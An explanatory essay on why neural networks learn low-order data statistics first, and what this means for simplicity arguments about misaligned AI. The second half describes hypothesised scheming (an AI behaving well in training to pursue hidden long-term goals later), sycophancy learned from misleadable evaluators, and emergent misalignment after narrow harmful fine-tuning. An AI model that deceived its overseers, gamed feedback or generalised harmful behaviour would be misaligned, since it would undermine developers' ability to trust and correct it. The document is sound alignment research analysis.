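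The same theory applies to diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise from them. In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt trained a U-Net, a convolutional network common in such models, on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. They tested it on real images and on Gaussian samples with the same mean and covariance. For about the first 1,000 training steps, the U-Net denoised real images no better than the Gaussian samples. Pairwise correlations are enough for rough denoising because they measure how well a pixel can be predicted from its neighbours. The network did better on real images only later in training, and the order was the same for a set of celebrity faces.

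A one-neuron denoiser provably shows the same contrast as a classifier. It needs at least about d³ examples to learn from the fourth cumulant if the hidden variables are independent, and about d if they are correlated. The timescales are not expected to match the experiment exactly, because the proofs concern online SGD and the U-Net was trained with Adam. The proofs also fix the length of the weight vector. Without that constraint, many activation functions make the weights shrink towards zero, and the neuron never finds v. Wide two-layer networks trained with Adam did find v in simulations, so a single neuron's failure can be a misleading guide to what larger networks learn.

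### Amplitude and phase

Natural images have another property that speeds up higher-order learning. Any image is a sum of waves of brightness, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (which determines where its crests fall). If the statistics of the images are the same at every position, as they nearly are for a texture such as cotton, the amplitudes determine the covariances between pixels. The phases contain the higher-order correlations that the amplitudes don't determine, and they also encode edges. In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) combined the amplitudes of a snake photograph with the phases of a bird photograph, and the result looked like a noisy picture of the bird.

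They used the same method to find out what a network relies on. They trained a two-layer network to tell cotton from lace in patches of 16 × 16 pixels, then tested it on patches whose phases they had swapped between the classes. At first it did about equally well on swapped and normal patches, so it was relying on amplitude. Later it did worse on the swapped patches because it had begun to use phase.

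Ricci and colleagues prove that if the classes differ only in phase and all waves are equally strong on average, a single neuron needs about N³ examples, where N is the number of pixels. For a 16 × 16 patch, that is about 17 million. But in photographs, a wave's amplitude is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency. To isolate the effect of this power law, they gave cotton and lace patches the same amplitudes, so that the two classes differed only in phase. The network learned much sooner when these amplitudes followed the natural power law than when all waves were equally strong. A ResNet18 trained on ImageNet photographs also learned sooner with natural amplitudes.

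Strong waves amplify whatever signal their phases carry. If the informative wave is among the strongest, the calculation suggests that the number of examples needed falls from about N³ to about N. Ricci and colleagues prove how the amplitudes enter the loss, but they only conjecture the result about training time. In simulation, the neuron first aligned with all the strong waves, then lost its alignment with those that did not help classification.

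Learning amplitude before phase is different from spectral bias, the tendency Rahaman and colleagues found for networks to learn the low-frequency parts of a function first. Amplitude and phase are properties of the input, and a wave of any frequency has both.

### Data without a simple signal

In all these cases, low-order statistics give the network something useful to learn. But in Székely and colleagues' task, both classes have the same mean and covariance, so the network can't use these statistics to succeed early in training. Parity is a more extreme case, where the label is whether a string of random bits contains an odd number of ones, and knowing all the bits but one doesn't help predict it. *Unlearnable phases of matter* (2026) links the well-known difficulty that networks have with parities of many bits to a preference for functions built from products of only a few.

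Batterman and Woodward argue that an explanation of what networks learn must include the structure of the world. In a photograph, for example, brightness changes slowly within an object and abruptly at its edge, and this happens at every scale. Learning may fail on data without such structure. On this view, starting with low-order statistics works well because natural classes usually differ in them.

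The data can also determine whether a network ever gets beyond a simple rule. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. All the training questions fit both a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and a rule that moves the main clause's auxiliary. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the main-clause rule gives a grammatical question, while the first-auxiliary rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

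Some of the training sets also included statements for the model to copy. When no copied statement had a clause in the middle, as the unicorn sentence does, none of 50 runs learned the main-clause rule. When all the copied statements had one, the models strongly favoured that rule. Mixtures of sentence types made many runs unstable, and the stable runs ended with either 0% or 100% accuracy on the unicorn-type questions, depending on the random seed. Every model scored 100% on questions like those in training, so ordinary test accuracy did not show which rule it had learned. The first-verb rule resembles n-gram prediction but is not a moment of the data, so these results are only indirect evidence about the distributional simplicity bias.

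Even when low-order signals are available, networks may not learn the higher orders one by one. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) analyses wide networks learning to imitate another network. The first- and second-order components changed first. The components of order three and above began to change later, and their dynamics were strongly coupled.

### The effect of the optimiser

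Belrose and colleagues found the usual order in image networks whether they were trained with SGD or AdamW, but networks trained with some newer optimisers learn more evenly. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) examines Muon, an optimiser used to train large language models such as DeepSeek-V4. Muon rescales each update to a weight matrix so that the update has equal size in all its independent directions.

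In a two-layer linear network, ordinary gradient descent learns the components of the task one at a time, and a component of strength s takes a time proportional to 1/s. A simplified version of the Muon optimizer learns all the components simultaneously, and each takes a time proportional to √s. A component of strength 4 therefore takes a quarter as long as one of strength 1 under gradient descent, but twice as long under the simplified Muon, which finishes learning the weaker component first.

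*From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) shows that batch size affects whether the Muon optimizer learns components together or one by one. For a single component, Muon in effect keeps the sign of the gradient and discards its size, so gradients of 0.1 and 0.2 produce equal steps. Small batches add noise that sometimes flips the sign, and it does so more often for the smaller gradient. With noise of standard deviation 1, the average signs are about 0.08 and 0.16, so the larger gradient produces about twice the movement. In the paper's experiments, small batches restored one-by-one learning in a matrix task and led to simpler internal representations, as measured by effective rank, in vision and language models.

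Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* that, in a simplified transformer, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) also spreads early learning time more evenly over features than gradient descent does. SAM computes each update after nudging the weights in the direction that most increases the loss, which steers training towards solutions where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss.

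These results cover only second-order signals. The features in Gangavarapu and colleagues' proof are directions of the input covariance, ranked by strength, and the components in the linear networks come from the covariance between inputs and outputs. The proofs show that an optimiser can change which second-order signal a model learns first, but not that it can make a model learn a fourth-order signal before a second-order one.

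### Low-order or merely common

Biderman and colleagues suggest that networks may simply favour common patterns, which happen to be low-order in natural data. If so, changing how often a pattern appears should change when a network learns it. Chan and colleagues' experiment with equally common names fits this prediction, as does a second result from Gangavarapu and colleagues. They used a small model to find which examples in a mathematics data set it was slow to learn, then repeated those examples when fine-tuning larger models. This raised accuracy by up to 18% in relative terms, while repeating random examples made little difference and repeating easy ones reduced accuracy.

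However, frequency cannot explain why the neuron learns the covariance signal first in the mixed cumulant model. Every structured input carries both the covariance signal and the cumulant signal, so the two are equally common, yet the neuron needs about d examples to learn the covariance signal and about d³ to learn the cumulant signal. A statistic's order can therefore affect how quickly it is learned, apart from its frequency. In ordinary text, the effects of order and frequency are hard to separate because a word pair is always at least as common as any longer phrase that contains it.

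## What it means for simplicity arguments about misaligned AI

Arguments about misaligned AI also rely on a bias towards simplicity, but usually in a model's goals. The main worry is scheming, or deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. A schemer and a model with the intended goals could behave identically throughout training, so the training data alone would not determine which one results. The outcome would depend on inductive biases, the tendencies of a training method to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

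### Why simplicity might favour scheming

Evan Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) compares three kinds of model that would all perform perfectly in training. An internally aligned model has the intended goal built in. A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what its developers want and doing it. A deceptively aligned model has some other long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, and behaves well so that training does not remove that goal.

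If path dependence is low, similar training runs converge on the same solution whatever happens early on, and Hubinger expects that solution to be a simple one. An algorithm is simple in this sense if the code needed to write it down is short. Hubinger assumes that all three models need the same knowledge of the world and ability to plan, so their code differs only in the part that specifies the goal. An internally aligned model needs code for the whole intended goal, which may be very complex. A schemer can have any long-term goal, including one that takes very little code to specify, and can work out at run time what its developers want. This extra reasoning makes a schemer slower, but Hubinger argues that strong pressure for speed would make models generalise worse.

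The closely related counting argument is that far more goals would lead a model to scheme than would match the developers' intentions, so training seems more likely to produce a schemer.

If path dependence is high, the final model depends on the route training takes. Hubinger imagines a model that first learns a rough proxy for the intended goal. Improving the proxy brings diminishing returns, so the model comes to understand its own training before the proxy is perfect. Turning the proxy into a long-term goal is then a small change with a large benefit, because it gives the model a reason to use everything it knows about the training objective. Hubinger leans slightly towards low path dependence but expects deception by default whether path dependence is high or low.

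The order in which a model learns things could also prevent scheming. A language model learns what it means to follow instructions during pretraining, when it only predicts text and long-term goals would be of little help. Fine-tuning would then only have to connect the model's behaviour to a concept it has already learned. Gradient descent improves performance on the current batch, so it is hard to see why it would create goals that extend beyond the current task before the intended goal had taken hold. This argument depends on the model learning what its developers want before it acquires a long-term goal of its own. Hubinger guesses that pretraining alone will not produce deception, because predicting text is a simple objective, but a goal such as maximising human approval may be much harder to learn correctly.

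### How much a simpler goal would save

Carlsmith (2023), in *Simplicity arguments*, accepts Hubinger's picture for the sake of argument and estimates that the saving is tiny. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most about a million parameters, so leaving one out would save about a millionth of the model. But a schemer can't leave out the concept of honesty, because it has to understand what its developers want to be able to pretend to want the same thing.

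A simpler goal saves parameters only in the part of the model that points to a concept and makes it the goal. With 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from, a 50-bit label can pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, the saving is at most about 50 parameters out of a trillion. Carlsmith adds that a schemer might need extra parameters to reason about when to behave well.

Whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on how training selects for simplicity. Carlsmith finds it most plausible that simpler algorithms help by freeing parameters for other uses, in which case saving 50 parameters would be negligible. But in Solomonoff induction, a theoretical model of ideal prediction, each extra bit halves a program's prior probability, so a program 50 bits shorter would be about 10¹⁵ times more probable. Neither Hubinger nor Carlsmith measures how strongly real training penalises goals that take more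 bits to specify.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject both the counting and the simplicity arguments. They point out that similar counting would predict that neural networks never generalise. In one experiment they cite, a network learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that fits those 992 examples gives wrong answers elsewhere, yet trained networks do generalise. They also parody the simplicity argument by arguing that a constant answer outside the training set is simpler than a correct one, so training should favour overfitting. This parody is weaker than the counting objection because a program that is right only on the training examples must also store them.

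In a comment on the essay, Steven Byrnes replies that counting and simplicity arguments are equivalent if one counts programs instead of functions. Many more programs of a given length implement a short rule than a long one, because the bits that the short rule leaves unused can take any value. Counting programs therefore predicts that networks will generalise, so the comparison with overfitting fails. This makes the form of the argument valid again, but its conclusion now depends on whether training favours short programs.

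### Goals have no moment order

None of these arguments about misaligned AI uses the distributional simplicity bias as evidence. Hubinger cites grokking, in which a network finds an exact solution only after long training, and work by Mingard and colleagues that compares trained networks with randomly drawn ones. Carlsmith also uses Mingard's work when discussing whether SGD favours simplicity. Belrose and Pope cite the bias towards low-frequency functions as evidence against scheming, because a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. They do not cite the distributional simplicity bias, even though they also worked on the experiments with grafted images and nonsense text. The argument that pretraining prevents scheming rests on reasoning about gradient descent.

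The result would not directly support a claim about goals. The goal of collecting gold coins, for example, is not a statistic of the inputs, so it has no moment order.

Even for patterns in data, moment order can be a poor guide to description length. A very short program can compute parity, but parity depends on every bit at once. The covariance matrix of CIFAR-10 images has about 4.7 million distinct entries, yet networks use covariances early. In the mixed cumulant model, each of the two hidden directions takes d numbers to write down, but a neuron needs far more examples to find the cumulant direction than the other. "Simplicity bias" also has other meanings. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) lists earlier measures, such as how close a decision boundary is to linear, and proposes one that uses frequency.

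The distributional result also concerns the order in which networks learn, whereas the counting argument, Carlsmith's estimate and Hubinger's low-path-dependence case all concern the final model. Networks rely less on low-order statistics as training continues, so their early reliance on them is weak evidence about the final model. The bigram subnetworks show that what a language model learns early can remain in it, but the part that remains need not determine what the model does.

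The experiments on distributional simplicity bias used fixed collections of images or text. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out in *You Are What You Eat* that in reinforcement learning, a model's actions change the data it learns from. An agent trained on long tasks might still learn low-order patterns first, but experiments on fixed data cannot show that it does.

### What learning order can support

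The distributional result shows that training can follow a regular order across architectures and random seeds. Arguments from learning order depend on some such regularity, because without it nobody could predict what a model would acquire first. But the result does not show whether a model would acquire a long-term goal before it understood the intended goal.

A regular learning order also does not imply high path dependence. Hubinger allows for an intermediate case in which similar runs converge and early training also predicts the final model. Runs can also start alike and end differently. In experiments by Qin and colleagues, for example, the random seed determined which grammatical rule a transformer learned.

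The bias also makes networks likely to rely on shallow cues early in training. For example, a model trained on human ratings might learn that longer answers score better before it learns what makes an answer good. Whether it keeps this shortcut depends on how much a better rule would improve its performance in training.

### When a shortcut persists

A cue that already gives low loss leaves little pressure to learn more. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, make this precise by treating learning as compression. A rule's total cost is

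L + N × D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per example needed to correct the rule's predictions. The theory predicts that a network will learn the rule with the lowest total.

For example, suppose that a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and has D = 0.5, while the intended rule takes 1,100 bits and has D = 0.1. The intended rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.4 bits per example, so its total description length becomes shorter after 2,500 examples. If the shortcut had D = 0.11, this would take 100,000 examples. If the shortcut fitted the training data as well as the intended rule, no amount of similar data would make the intended rule's total shorter.

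Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits, which networks had to classify as smaller or larger than 5. In one version, the colour of a digit was a simple but unreliable cue, and networks relied on it when trained on few examples but relied on shape when trained on more. In another version, each image carried a watermark that predicted the label better than shape did, but only in the settings seen in training. There were many watermarks to memorise, so networks relied on shape when they had a moderate amount of data and switched to the watermarks when they had more. The amounts of data at which networks switched cues had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted amounts.

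A preference for simplicity therefore led to the wrong rule in the first version and delayed the wrong rule in the second. The experiments compare networks trained on different amounts of data rather than stages of a single training run. Their features are also easier to separate than many real cues.

Marty and colleagues do not cite the distributional result, but their method of estimating L links the two ideas. They add up the excess loss on new examples before a network has learned the rule, so a rule is simple if a network learns it from few examples. By this measure, the covariance direction in the mixed cumulant model is simpler than the cumulant direction. The link holds for features that help with prediction, but it still does not assign a moment order to a goal.

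An experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows a similar effect in reinforcement learning. They trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level, and it learned to go right instead. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay points out that placing the coin at random in just a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed the problem, because always going right then lost the agent enough reward to discourage it.

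This remedy works on shortcuts that cause mistakes in training. A successful schemer would recognise what the training episode required and do it, whatever its real goal. Its D could be as low as an aligned model's, so the compression account would again distinguish the two only by their difference in L, which Hubinger and Carlsmith dispute.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that a simple bias can work against alignment even without scheming. Human values may require many exceptions and subtle distinctions, and a heuristic that ignores some of them could be much simpler. Their argument uses singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many different weights give the same behaviour. In Bayesian inference, the approximate cost of a solution is

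nℓ + λ log n,

where n is the number of examples, ℓ is the average loss, and λ measures complexity. A simple solution has a low λ because a larger region of nearby weights works almost as well. If a heuristic has a loss 0.01 higher than the aligned solution but a λ lower by 10, the heuristic wins until n reaches about 9,100. A data set could therefore specify aligned behaviour perfectly and still produce something simpler.

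The theory describes Bayesian inference, and SGD may behave differently. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which small transformers approached a simpler solution before a more complex one, as the theory suggests, but in that experiment the simpler solution generalised and the more complex one memorised. They also cite the study which found that small transformers learn bigrams before longer sequences, but they do not cite Refinetti and colleagues or the later tests by Belrose and colleagues.

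### Random and systematic errors in feedback

Simplicity could help with alignment when feedback is noisy. If human raters make scattered mistakes, the intended rule may be simpler than a rule that reproduces every mistake. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) suggest that a pretrained model could then correct some of the errors in the feedback it receives. They cite experiments in which strong models trained on weaker models' labels avoided some of those models' mistakes. Their evidence for a simplicity bias comes from work on the functions that networks learn, including work by Nakkiran and Rahaman.

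A simple rule can fit systematic errors in feedback. If raters consistently reward agreement, for example, "agree with the user" fits the feedback well. Harris and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct, and rewarded it for accepting wrong answers too. After ordinary training, the model accepted 48% of wrong answers, about the same as before.

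They then added to each training prompt a description of how easily the evaluator could be misled. When the test prompts described a strict evaluator, the model accepted only 22% of wrong answers on average. In six of the nine training runs, the model learned to use the description well, and in the other three it remained sycophantic. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so this small experiment is also evidence of some path dependence in fine-tuning.

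### Why misalignment spreads

Emergent misalignment is a more direct test of which solutions fine-tuning favours. A language model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. A model that gave bad advice only about medicine would also fit the training data, so the question is why the broader change is easier to learn.

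*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), an early report on this work, shows that a narrow solution exists. Models trained with a penalty for changing their behaviour in other domains gave bad medical advice without becoming generally misaligned. In the later paper, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that the general solution was more stable and more efficient than the narrow one. A stable solution keeps its low loss when the weights change slightly, and an efficient one achieves low loss with a small change to the original model. These measures are closer to the breadth of low-loss regions in singular learning theory than to code length or moment order.

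A comment on the early report suggests a connection with statistical order. It treats a change of personality as "order 0" because the change applies to every input, and bad advice on one subject as "order 1" because it requires a correlation with the input. Measurements of stability and efficiency do not test this analogy, though it is appealing. Another commenter suggests that the narrow solution has higher loss because the model sometimes fails to recognise a medical question and is then heavily penalised.

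Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for alternative solutions by training with 29 different learning rate schedules. None gave better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. This suggests the outcome does not depend much on the schedule, although they tested only one model and one domain.

The cause of emergent misalignment is still an open question, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). Some of the reported effects depend on superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples at first seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but differences in response length explained most of this effect. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, they could move the models repeatedly between aligned and misaligned behaviour.
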